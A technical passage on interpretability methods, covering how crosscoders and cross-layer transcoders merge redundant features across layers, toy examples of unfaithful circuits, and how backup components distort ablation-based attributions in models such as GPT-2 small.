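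They also describe a different error, in which the penalty removes a weak copy altogether. An example with two layers shows how. Let layer 5 write a variable with strength 1 and layer 6 with strength 0.2, and let λ be 0.5. For each layer, training chooses the fitted strength w that minimises

(s − w)² + λw

where s is the true strength. The minimum is at w = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The fitted strengths are therefore 0.75 at layer 5 and 0 at layer 6, and the latent seems to live at layer 5 alone. The concatenated norm shrinks both strengths by the same proportion, to about 0.75 and 0.15, so the weak copy remains visible.

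Minder and colleagues had more success with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps only the nk highest-scoring latent activations, so k latents are active per input on average. In the two-layer example, a merged latent counts once toward this limit, while separate latents count twice. The merged latent also ranks higher, because the score is the activation times the sum of the decoder norms, which is 2 for the merged latent and 1 for each separate one. The crosscoder they trained this way showed very little of either error. BatchTopK should help across layers for the same reasons, though their experiments compared only models.

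The CLT of Ameisen and colleagues uses the concatenated norm inside another function. Each latent costs

λ tanh(c ‖D_i‖ z_i)

where D_i joins all of the latent's decoder vectors and c is a constant. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. With c = 1, the merged latent in the two-layer example costs 0.89 (leaving out λ) and the separate ones cost 1.52. With a much larger c, the costs approach 1 and 2, which is simply the number of active latents. The CLT's penalty therefore favours merging at any value of c, more strongly as c increases.

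### An 18-layer model

In preliminary work, Lindsey and colleagues tested how much a crosscoder gains from merging copies. They normalised each layer's activations so that every layer counted about equally, then trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs.

For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder's loss was substantially lower. The penalty here is the sum of norms, so merging latents doesn't reduce it. The improvement presumably came from the latents that merging freed for other features.

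The crosscoder used computation less efficiently, needing about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss at large budgets. Training one crosscoder latent takes as much computation as training 18 SAE latents. If both methods had trained for the same number of steps, one crosscoder latent would therefore have replaced about nine SAE latents. The researchers also tuned the number of steps, so nine is only a rough estimate.

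The crosscoder had a much larger advantage when reconstruction error was measured against the number of active latents in the whole model. Part of that advantage comes from how latents are counted, because a variable present at all 18 layers counts once in a crosscoder and up to 18 times in the SAEs.

The decoder norms show how far the merged latents extend. Some latents' norms dropped sharply on either side of their peak, but many latents had substantial norms at most or all of the layers. (Demou and colleagues use a separate measure, functional coherence, to test whether such a latent really depends on all those layers.) The researchers also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping to get most of the benefit with less compute. The loss improved fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18. No particular width captured most of the gain,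 which fits the wide variety of spans.

Decoder directions drifted in several ways. One example latent's direction turned gradually as its norm faded, and another's stayed nearly the same wherever the latent was strong. A third latent lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. A dictionary with one fixed direction per latent would have to split the third latent into several, even though it is active on the same inputs throughout.

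Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents to match the acausal version, although they used training computation slightly more efficiently. Merging copies may be harder for them because each latent reads only one layer and cannot combine evidence from later ones.

### Shorter paths in circuit tracing

A CLT also has to predict from one layer what later MLPs will write. In return, it shortens the graphs that researchers use to trace a computation. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph for each prompt in which the nodes are mostly active latents and the edges measure how much one latent contributes directly to another. Part of that contribution passes straight through the residual stream at one token position. If latent s reads at layer k and latent t reads at a later layer l, the weight of this part is

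(D_s^(k→k) + D_s^(k→k+1) + … + D_s^(k→l−1)) · E_t

where E_t is the encoder vector of t. All the writes that s makes before layer l go into the same sum.

Suppose six consecutive MLPs each write the same variable with strength 1, and a latent at layer 7 reads it. With per-layer transcoders, the graph has six latents for the variable, and if each one activates the next, the longest path to layer 7 has six steps. If a single CLT latent merges all six, the graph has one edge of weight 6 to the layer 7 latent.

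On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Both had 10 million latents in total. In the CLT's graph, latents at layer 1 replaced the path of seven Copenhagen latents described earlier. Merging the copies makes the graph easier to read, but it can also remove steps that the model really takes.

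Long chains are also harder to trace, because if the dictionary lacks a latent for one link, a researcher cannot follow the path back any further. This probably explains why the CLT and per-layer transcoders differ little on one of the paper's graph scores but much more on another. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from latents or tokens instead of reconstruction error. On one patent-related prompt, it was 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders. The replacement score counts only the influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through any error node. On the same prompt, it was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

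A crude calculation shows that path length could account for most of that gap. A path of 2.3 steps keeps about 60% of the influence if each step keeps 80%, and a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 40% if each step keeps 78%. The path lengths come from the Copenhagen prompt, so the close agreement is partly luck.

Ameisen and colleagues offer one reason why a model would repeat a variable. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows substantially from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner, who documented this in several model families, suggested that a model can make room for new information by writing it at a larger scale instead of erasing the old. Normalisation then shrinks what the model wrote earlier, so later layers have to write an early variable again to keep it readable. A CLT can represent all of these writes with one latent.

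The CLT is only an approximation. When the largest CLT replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. With the same training compute, they did better on some measures and about equally well on others. In an 18-layer model, CLTs need about nine times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders. Training a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take roughly 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU, by the paper's estimate.

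### What the training data leave out

A dictionary can merge only what appears in the activations it was trained on. If it was trained on the residual stream, we can't tell from the dictionary whether a layer has written a variable anew or the stream is only carrying forward an earlier write.

Suppose that in one model, layer 5 writes 6d and no later layer changes it, so the stream contains 6d after every layer from 5 to 20. In a second model, layer 5 also writes 6d, but the attention sublayer of every later layer cancels it and the MLP writes it again. The stream after each layer still contains 6d. Both models therefore supply the same training vectors, and a crosscoder trained on the stream would learn the same latent for both.

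The MLP outputs do differ, since they contain 6d once in one model and sixteen times in the other. A CLT trained on the second model would therefore have long decoder vectors at all sixteen layers. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but the same applies to smaller amounts, because the stream contains only the net result of what each layer adds and removes.

Decoder norms from the residual stream are therefore easy to misread. If the typical length of the stream doubles between layers 5 and 12, and researchers normalise each layer as Lindsey and colleagues did, an unchanged 6d is half as large after normalisation at layer 12, so its decoder norm falls although nothing has erased it. A norm that stays level suggests that later layers have added to the variable. The crosscoder's gain in the 18-layer experiment includes every feature that simply stayed in the stream, so it does not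 measure repeated computation.

Lindsey and colleagues also built a crosscoder that reads the stream before a single MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups. Some had decoder vectors almost entirely on the input side, some only on the output side, and some on both. The latents on the output side seem to be features that the MLP newly computed. One of them responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and drew its input from latents for the individual words. The latents on both sides represent features already in the stream that the MLP wrote again.

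Training on outputs doesn't help with dormant backups. In the earlier invented example, layer 5 writes 6d and layer 6 would write 4d only if layer 5 failed, so in ordinary runs layer 6 writes nothing along d. The best latent for the variable has a decoder vector at layer 5 and none at layer 6, where any contribution would increase both the error and the penalty. A model with no backup would produce the same activations in every ordinary run, and so the same training data. No dictionary trained on those data can therefore merge the backup with the main write, whatever penalty it uses or however it defines two writes as the same.

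If someone ablates layer 5, the model writes 4d at layer 6, but no latent has learned to predict this write, so most of the 4d will probably end up in the reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues mention a similar risk in their perturbation experiments, where initially inactive components could correct for the disturbance.

Real backups, such as the backup name movers of GPT-2 small, are also active in ordinary text, so a dictionary could learn latents for their writes. But a crosscoder would be unlikely to merge these latents with those for the main components. If layer 5 writes 6d on some sentences and layer 6 writes 4d on the rest, the two writes never occur together, and one activation cannot fit both. Comparing decoder directions might still pair the latents if both layers write along d. A CLT would not help with the backup name movers, because they are attention heads and a CLT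 only predicts MLP outputs.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest two ways to look for inactive latents that matter. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and found "can't answer" latents that the known name suppresses. They also propose ablating latents one at a time and noting which inactive ones switch on. Both methods need a dictionary that already has a latent for the missing write. To get a latent for a backup that never acts in ordinary text, researchers would have to include ablated runs in the training data and choose which components to ablate before knowing where the backups are.

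## Whether merged features match what the layers do

A dictionary trained across layers can reconstruct the activations well and still misrepresent how the layers produced them. A latent may have decoder vectors at many layers even though its activation depends on only one or two, as Demou and colleagues report for crosscoders. A latent may also combine several steps of a computation, as if the later steps only repeated the earliest one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes this problem in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

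### What a latent writes and what it reads

Researchers usually judge how many layers a crosscoder latent covers from the lengths of its decoder vectors. Demou and colleagues turn this into a single number. If D_l is a latent's decoder vector at layer l, its norm coherence is

c_norm = Σ_l ‖D_l‖ / max_l ‖D_l‖

Over L layers, this ranges from 1, when only one layer has a decoder vector, to L, when all the vectors are equally long.

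Their second measure looks at what the latent's activation z depends on. They replace the crosscoder's input from layer l with zeros, leave the other layers' inputs alone, and compute z again. The latent's sensitivity to layer l is the average relative change:

S_l = E[ |z(x) − z(x without layer l)| / (z(x) + ε) ]

Functional coherence is then

c_func = Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l

The constant ε, 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The average presumably covers only tokens on which the latent is active, since otherwise a single token where the zeros switched the latent on could outweigh millions of others. This procedure changes only the crosscoder's input. The language model runs without any ablation, so no later layer can compensate.

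A latent might cover eight layers, with decoder vectors of length 1 at four of them and 0.8 at the other four, which gives it a norm coherence of 7.2. If its activation on a typical token is 10, and the eight layers contribute 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, then zeroing them one at a time changes the activation by 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10%, and 0% for the last three. Dividing the sum of these changes, 100%, by the largest, 50%, gives a functional coherence of 2.

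Demou and colleagues found similar values in a standard crosscoder trained on eight layers of Pythia-410M. Norm coherence averaged above 7, and functional coherence averaged about 2. They conclude that a latent draws on two layers on average.

That conclusion is a little too specific. In the example, five layers contribute. When the contributions are all positive and simply add up, functional coherence is 1 divided by the largest layer's share, so a value of 2 means one layer supplies half the activation. The other half could come from one more layer or from all seven.

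The score also depends on how far a latent usually is above its activation threshold. If the latent in the example needed at least 9.5 to be active, losing any one of the five contributing layers would make it inactive. Its functional coherence would then be 5, even though the encoder is the same.

### Factorised weights and masked layers

Demou and colleagues attribute the low scores to two properties of the standard crosscoder. Each layer has independent encoder and decoder matrices, and the training loss doesn't depend on how many layers a latent reads. They changed both properties in the fmxcoder (factorised masked crosscoder).

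To link the layers, they compute every encoder weight from three smaller matrices. The weight for dimension j of the stream, latent i and layer l is

E_jil = Tr(A_j B_i C_l)

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A_j belongs to the dimension, B_i to the latent and C_l to the layer. All latents share the A and C matrices, so a training update that improves one latent at one layer also shifts other latents and layers. The decoder has the same form.

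In GPT-2 small, each B_i has 244 × 25 = 6,100 entries, while a latent in a standard crosscoder has 8 × 768 = 6,144 encoder weights, so the factorised form seems to restrict an individual latent very little at this size. Its benefits may come more from how sharing changes training than from any limit on what a latent can represent.

The other change is to hide layers at random. For each training token, the researchers set each layer's input to zero with probability p, usually 5%, and the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. Suppose a variable has strength 1 and the encoder can read it equally well at every layer. A latent that reads only one layer drops to zero on 5% of tokens, which gives a mean squared error of 0.05. A latent that takes an eighth of its activation from each layer has an error of only about 0.008. Masking therefore favors latents that read more layers.

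On Pythia-410M, factorisation alone left functional coherence at about 2, and adding 5% masking roughly doubled it. The researchers also probed the latents on six text classification tasks. For each task, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The average scores were as follows.

| Model | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised, 5% masking |
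|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders scored below the SAE baseline on three of the models but 1.9 points above it on GPT-2 small, although the paper's abstract says they fail to reach the baseline. The lead on GPT-2 small comes entirely from one task, built on a multilingual corpus of parliamentary proceedings, on which the crosscoder scored 85.0 and the SAE 67.4. On the other five tasks, the crosscoder averaged 64.2, slightly below the SAE's 65.4.

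Factorisation also cut the standard crosscoder's reconstruction error by roughly 30% to 50%, although the SAEs still had a lower error on Gemma.

The version without masking had the best probing scores, but its functional coherence on Pythia-410M was no higher than the standard crosscoder's. Masking raised coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. Low functional coherence therefore can't be the main reason standard crosscoders did badly on the probes. In three of the four models, masking reduced the lead of a simpler factorisation over SAEs to about one point.

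They also cite the latents' meanings as evidence for the value of coherence. In Gemma, the latents with the highest functional coherence responded to groups such as verbs of advocacy or US states and cities, while those with the lowest responded to digits or closing brackets. GPT-4o-mini judged 405 of the standard crosscoder's 16,384 latents in Gemma to be clearly semantic, compared with 3,319 for the fmxcoder. But this comparison used only the version with both changes, so factorisation may account for much of the difference. All these results come from single training runs on eight middle layers of each model.

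### Whether low functional coherence is a fault

Norm coherence describes a latent's decoder and functional coherence describes its encoder, so the two can differ without anything being wrong. For example, a CLT latent reads one layer by design, so its functional coherence is always 1, but it may correctly predict what many later layers write.

Low functional coherence may even result from redundancy. Suppose that a variable has the same strength s at all eight layers, and that the encoder gives layer l a weight of w_l. The latent's activation is then

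z = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_8) s

Any positive weights that add up to 1 give the same activation and the same reconstruction error. Putting all the weight on one layer gives a functional coherence of 1, and spreading it evenly gives 8. The loss is the same in both cases, so we can infer little from a low score about whether the variable is present at all eight layers.

Averaging over neighbouring layers probably removes little of the interference. The researchers trained on the residual stream, where most of what is present at one layer is still there at the next, so interfering features carry over along with the variable itself. Averaging would help if each layer added independent noise to the variable, because some of that noise would cancel.

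An encoder can read a variable that eight layers compute together without reading all eight layers. If each layer adds the vector d to the residual stream, the stream contains 8d after the last one, and an encoder can read the total there. A crosscoder trained on the layers' separate outputs would have to read all of them to get the same total. With residual-stream dictionaries, functional coherence therefore cannot show how many layers computed the variable.

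The decoder vectors are also some evidence that these latents span layers. In a well-trained crosscoder, a long decoder vector at a layer lowers the reconstruction error only if the activations there vary with the latent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly interpreted their crosscoder's advantage over separate SAEs as a sign of a lot of linearly correlated structure across layers.

The results with masking also fit this explanation. On Pythia-410M, raising p from 0 to 10% roughly doubled functional coherence, from 2 to 4, while reconstruction error rose by only about 5%. Latents could hardly have started to use more layers with so small a rise in error if those layers hadn't carried much of the same information. This evidence is not conclusive, because each training run produces its own latents, and the ones that read more layers may represent different variables from those learned without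 masking.

A more direct test would be to predict one latent's activation from each layer separately. If the activation can be predicted well from every layer, the narrow encoder is harmless, but if only one layer is enough to predict it, the long decoder vectors at the other layers are misleading. Demou and colleagues do not report such a test, so their low scores show that standard crosscoders read few layers, but not that these crosscoders fail to find variables shared across layers.

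### A two-step circuit with a one-step description

Merging can also combine layers that do different computations. A CLT latent that reads an early layer can write to all later MLPs, including those that compute something new from intermediate results. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that a crosscoder's simpler causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network with hand-set weights.

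The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Its first MLP has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If the two are equal, both e and f are zero. So e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second MLP has a single neuron:

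i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 only if both XORs are true. The four inputs, the four intermediate values and the result each have a separate direction in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both reproduced the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second MLP read e, f, g and h, and its latents were active only when the whole expression was true, as in the real network. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer latents.

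Eight of the first-layer latents worked as a lookup table. Four each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final result together. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

It is easy to build such a shortcut by hand. The unit

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

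is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and it is 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three more units with the signs changed cover the remaining true cases, and the four together give exactly i. No single unit could compute the expression in one step, just as no single unit can detect every pair of numbers that sum to 5, but a table with one unit per case can.

If an experimenter removes e, f, g and h from the second MLP's input, that MLP computes ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input, and the network no longer produces the answer. The CLT's circuit incorrectly implies that the answer should survive, because in that circuit the result comes straight from the inputs.

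A lookup table is unusually easy with only sixteen inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be infeasible with many more. For an AND of n XORs, the two-step network needs 2n + 1 neurons and the table needs 2^n units, so for n = 10 the network needs 21 neurons and the table needs 1,024 units. But the sparsity penalty would not discourage the larger table, because it applies only to active latents, and at most one of the table's units is active on any input. Only the sizes of the dictionary and the training data would limit the table.

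### Why extra writes cost so little

The researchers attribute this to the same property of the training loss that leads a CLT to merge redundant copies. Once a latent is active, giving it a decoder vector for another layer raises the loss much less than activating a new latent there. The loss doesn't distinguish between a later write that repeats an earlier one and one that depends on it.

As a result, the researchers expect at least some depth collapse, in which early latents take over a computation that the model performs in several steps. They consider the most promising remedy to be summing the decoder norms of the separate layers, so that two decoder vectors are penalized as much as two latents. They had not yet trained a CLT this way when they published the idea. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models replied that it changed little about how active latents were distributed over the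 layers.

The tanh in the penalty may explain why. In the two-layer example from the previous section, adding the norms separately raises the penalty for a merged latent only from 0.89 to tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, far below the 1.52 for two latents. A fair test of the remedy would therefore also have to change the tanh.

Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would require about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. This would prevent long jumps and training would take much less compute, but it wouldn't fix the XOR network, whose two steps are in neighbouring layers. The researchers haven't tested this proposal either.

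### Telling a step from a copy

The researchers suggest comparing the directions of the earlier and later writes to decide whether the earlier one is a real intermediate step. In the XOR network, the first MLP writes along the directions for e, f, g and h, and the second writes along a perpendicular direction for i, so the first MLP can't just be writing an early portion of i. The researchers call a result like this unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit.

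Perpendicular writes would be weaker evidence of separate variables in a trained language model, because Lindsey and colleagues found variables that kept the same pattern of activity while their directions changed rapidly from layer to layer. Comparing when two features are active helps show whether they represent the same variable. In the XOR network, e and i are each active on four of the 16 inputs, but they have only two in common.

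The researchers also recommend cutting the extra edge from the earlier layer to the later one. As in the French example, this removes the later layer's contribution both in a chain of steps and under amplification. A researcher therefore needs to cut the edge to find out whether the later layer depends on the earlier one, and to compare directions and activity to find out whether the later layer writes something new.

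Some readers questioned whether the toy example matters, and one pointed out that a single layer can compute the same function. The researchers replied that the real circuit still has two steps, and that a CLT is meant to explain how the model solved the task, not just reproduce its output.

Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they make wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The hand-built units above fail this test. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network computes e = 2 and i = 1. The first lookup unit computes ReLU(3 + 0 − 3) = 0, and the others are also zero, so the table outputs 0. This calculation uses the idealised table, so the trained CLT may behave differently.

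The researchers agreed that such a test would be interesting, but they consider faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but their circuits would differ.

### Comparisons in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the researchers compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders instead. They trained both for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 latents per layer and a target of about 12 to 15 active at a time. To make the comparison fair, they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly with one summed loss. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers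 at all layers.

The researchers consider having more active latents in early layers than in later ones the most direct sign of depth collapse, but correct merging would also produce this imbalance. If six layers write the same variable and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represents it with one latent at the earliest layer, each of the other five layers has one fewer active latent. The imbalance shows that early latents do more of the predicting, but not whether they replace repeated copies of a variable or separate steps of a computation.

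For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used existing dictionaries and built attribution graphs for each prompt. They then calculated what share of the positive contributions to the model's top prediction came from latents at layers 0 to n:

F(n) = (positive edge weights from layers 0 to n) / (all positive edge weights)

This share grew roughly in proportion to depth with per-layer transcoders, but nearly everything came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT. The number of prompts is unclear, since the text gives 60 and the figure's caption gives 45.

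Part of this difference may come from how latents are assigned to layers. A CLT latent counts towards the layer it reads from, even if the write that affects the prediction is at layer 20. A variable that the model detects at layer 0 and writes again at many later layers would move the CLT's total towards layer 0, even if no intermediate steps were lost. The two dictionaries also came from different training projects, so they differ in more than how far their latents can write.

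In a case study of the MIT software licence, the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had two relevant groups of latents in late layers, one that promotes forms of "sell" and one that is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes such verbs. According to the researchers, the model combines general grammar with some memorisation of the licence.

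The researchers tested the verb latents on other text. The latents were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 generated prompts with verb lists and in none of 20 controls. When they pushed the latents' activity in the opposite direction, the prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". A similar change occurred in a licence they had made up.

The CLT had no counterpart to the verb latents. In its graph, a latent for "sell" and one for the commas in this list of verbs connected mainly to latents at layers 0 and 1, which suggests that the model memorised the text. One reader thought the example showed only that the CLT had missed a feature in this case. The researchers replied that this was their point, since the training loss encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers. They said they were working on more examples.

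The steering experiment is good evidence that later parts of the model respond to the verb direction. It is weaker evidence that the model uses this direction to complete the licence, because steering a latent strongly enough can change a prediction that normally depends on something else. The researchers also leave open the possibility that the CLT is right here and the intermediate structure is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

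### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example of such an invention. The model is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately, with two neurons per input:

y_k = ReLU(x_k) + ReLU(−x_k)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single input p, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional latent, with no counterpart in the layer, that responded to p as a whole and output p.

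The extra latent lowers the sparsity penalty, because one active latent can handle an input that would otherwise need three. It appeared only when the training data repeated an input and the loss included a sparsity penalty. Both conditions may apply to the MIT licence, which appears in much public code, so a transcoder could memorise the text even if the model doesn't.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. In the true layer, changing x_2 affects only y_2, but in the transcoder it also affects y_1 and y_3 when the memorised latent is active. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed that latent in the toy model, though some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah presents these ideas with low confidence. He doesn't expect the Jacobians to match perfectly in real models, where superposition adds many small entries that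 a good dictionary should ignore.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders and of the MLPs they imitate had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Almost all of that similarity came from latents whose encoder and decoder closely matched a single MLP neuron. The remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05. Agreement with a per-layer transcoder is therefore a poor standard for judging a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

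Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Latents with a larger share of their decoder in later layers tended to have encoders that resembled any single neuron less. The correlation between that share and the resemblance ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the model and layer. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the connections to later layers are unfaithful.

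Correct merging could produce the same correlation. If neurons in several layers jointly compute a feature, a latent that represents the whole feature shouldn't match any one of them. Testing for resemblance to a single neuron is reasonable when a latent describes one layer, but it would wrongly penalize a latent that correctly describes several.

Interventions in the model itself avoid this problem. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of CLT latents and compared the effects in the original model with those in its CLT-based replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. On single prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph also predicted fairly well how much ablating the first would affect the second, with a rank correlation of 0.72. These averages support many of the connections in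 CLT graphs, but they can't confirm a particular merged latent. For the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents, the researchers say that the CLT hides the mutual reinforcement and is unfaithful to the extent that the model really works that way.

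## How redundancy distorts causal attributions

Researchers mainly test what a dictionary implies by intervening on the model, but redundancy distorts the results of interventions too. If one component can replace part of what another wrote, the replaced component can look essential or almost irrelevant, depending on how researchers measure its effect.

### One pair of components, several measures

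Suppose two components, A and B, both add to the correct answer's logit. In the intact model, A adds 3 and B, which comes later, adds 0.5. If A is removed, B adds 2.6 instead. If B is removed, A still adds 3, because B can't affect an earlier component. The output is therefore 3.5 with both components, 3 with A alone, 2.6 with B alone and 0 with neither. The measures below are all calculated from these four outputs.

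| Measure | A | B | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 3 | 0.5 | What the component writes in the intact model |
| Total effect | 0.9 | 0.5 | The loss from removing only this component |
| Effect once the other is gone | 3 | 2.6 | The loss from removing this component second |
| Shapley value | 1.95 | 1.55 | The component's loss averaged over both orders of removal |

Removing both components causes a drop of 3.5 logits, although the drops from removing each one alone add up to only 1.4. The 2.1-logit difference is the extra amount that B writes when A is removed. This extra output offsets most of the damage from removing A, but removing B as well eliminates it.

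The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. If an experimenter removes A first, the losses are 0.9 for A and then 2.6 for B. If B goes first, they are 0.5 for B and then 3 for A. Averaging each component's losses over the two orders gives Shapley values of (0.9 + 3)/2 = 1.95 for A and (2.6 + 0.5)/2 = 1.55 for B. These add up to the whole joint loss of 3.5. Each component gets its total effect plus half of the 2.1 by which the joint loss exceeds the sum of the two total effects.

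Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A researcher needs the direct effects to explain how the intact model produced this answer, and the 0.9 figure to predict what happens when someone deletes A. Finding out what it would take to eliminate the behaviour requires removing both components. The Shapley values divide the credit, but they don't predict the result of any single experiment, since no removal here lowers the output by 1.95. Two independent components that always wrote 1.95 and 1.55 would have the same Shapley values without any redundancy.

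GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. In the experiments of Gong and colleagues, the three main name movers directly contributed 2.52 to a logit difference of 2.57, and the eight backup heads contributed 0.57. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, removing the backups reduced it by 0.30, and removing both groups reduced it by 1.30. If we treat each group as a single component, these reductions give Shapley values of 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. That measure rates the two groups as about equally important, although the name movers directly contribute more than four times as much in the intact model.

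The joint loss of 1.30 is also far smaller than the 3.09 that the two groups contribute directly, because other heads respond too. After the name movers were removed, the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, to 1.68. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. An analysis restricted to the eleven known heads would therefore miss about half of the heads' response.

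### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation face the same problem. On a simple counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The theory has trouble with overdetermination, in which two causes are each sufficient for the effect. If two people each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down, the theory implies that neither person caused the fire, because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match.

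Preemption is a related case in which only one of the potential causes acts. Suppose the first person drops a match, and the second would have dropped one only if the first hadn't. The first person clearly caused the fire, even though the forest would have burned anyway.

A and B are closer to preemption, because B writes only 0.5 logits when A is intact, although it can write 2.6. These theories are about whether an event happened, so suppose that the model answers correctly whenever the output exceeds 2 logits. Removing A leaves 2.6 logits and removing B leaves 3. The model still answers correctly in both cases, so neither is a cause by the simple test.

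McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact model or to the circuits that compensate for its loss. They suggested that actual causality, a framework from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's 2016 book, might help answer this, but they did not apply it. In one version of Halpern's definition, we may hold some variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If we hold B at 0.5 and remove A, the output falls to 0.5 and the model loses the answer, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because removing it leaves A's 3 logits in place.

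Researchers also hold other components at their actual values when they measure a direct effect. Halpern's framework therefore supports using direct effects to decide which component produced the answer in a case like this one.

The result is different for true overdetermination. If A and B each write 3 logits whatever the other does, then removing one leaves 3, even if the other is held at its actual value. The model loses the answer only if both are removed. By the same definition, the pair is the cause, and each component is only part of it.

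The framework doesn't provide a complete measure of importance, because its verdict depends on where we draw the line between a right and a wrong answer, even though the components behave the same wherever we draw it. With a threshold of 2.8 logits, removing A alone makes the answer wrong, so A passes even the simple test. With a threshold of 3.2, B also counts as a cause.

### Why single ablations and gradients miss backups

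Methods for finding circuits often remove one component at a time and discard those whose removal has little effect. This works badly when two components act like an OR gate, in which either one is enough to produce the output. Removing just one leaves the output unchanged, so both seem unnecessary.

The same thing happens with A and B if the method discards every component whose total effect is below 1 logit. Both fall below that limit when tested separately, but discarding both reduces the output to zero. A method that deletes components one at a time avoids this, but its result depends on the order. If it deletes A first, B's effect rises to 2.6, so the final circuit contains only B, which writes just a seventh of the output in the intact model. If it deletes B first, it keeps only A, so neither circuit shows that the model has two ways to produce the answer.

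McGrath and colleagues first noticed the Hydra effect while working on automated ablations of this kind. They warned that ranking components by total effect doesn't fully reflect the structure of the intact model, but they expected some signal to remain because compensation is usually incomplete. In the example, A still ranks above B, but its total effect is only 1.8 times B's, while its direct effect is six times B's.

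We can also start with both components removed and restore one at a time. Restoring A alone brings back 3 logits, and restoring B alone brings back 2.6, so each can produce most of the output by itself. With an AND gate, where both components are necessary, removing either one destroys the output and restoring only one has no effect. Gong and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who combine removal and restoration tests to recover OR-like paths that standard searches can miss.

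Ablating every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies each component's output by the derivative of the score with respect to that output. This gives estimates for all components with one forward and one backward pass, but a derivative describes only small changes around the intact state.

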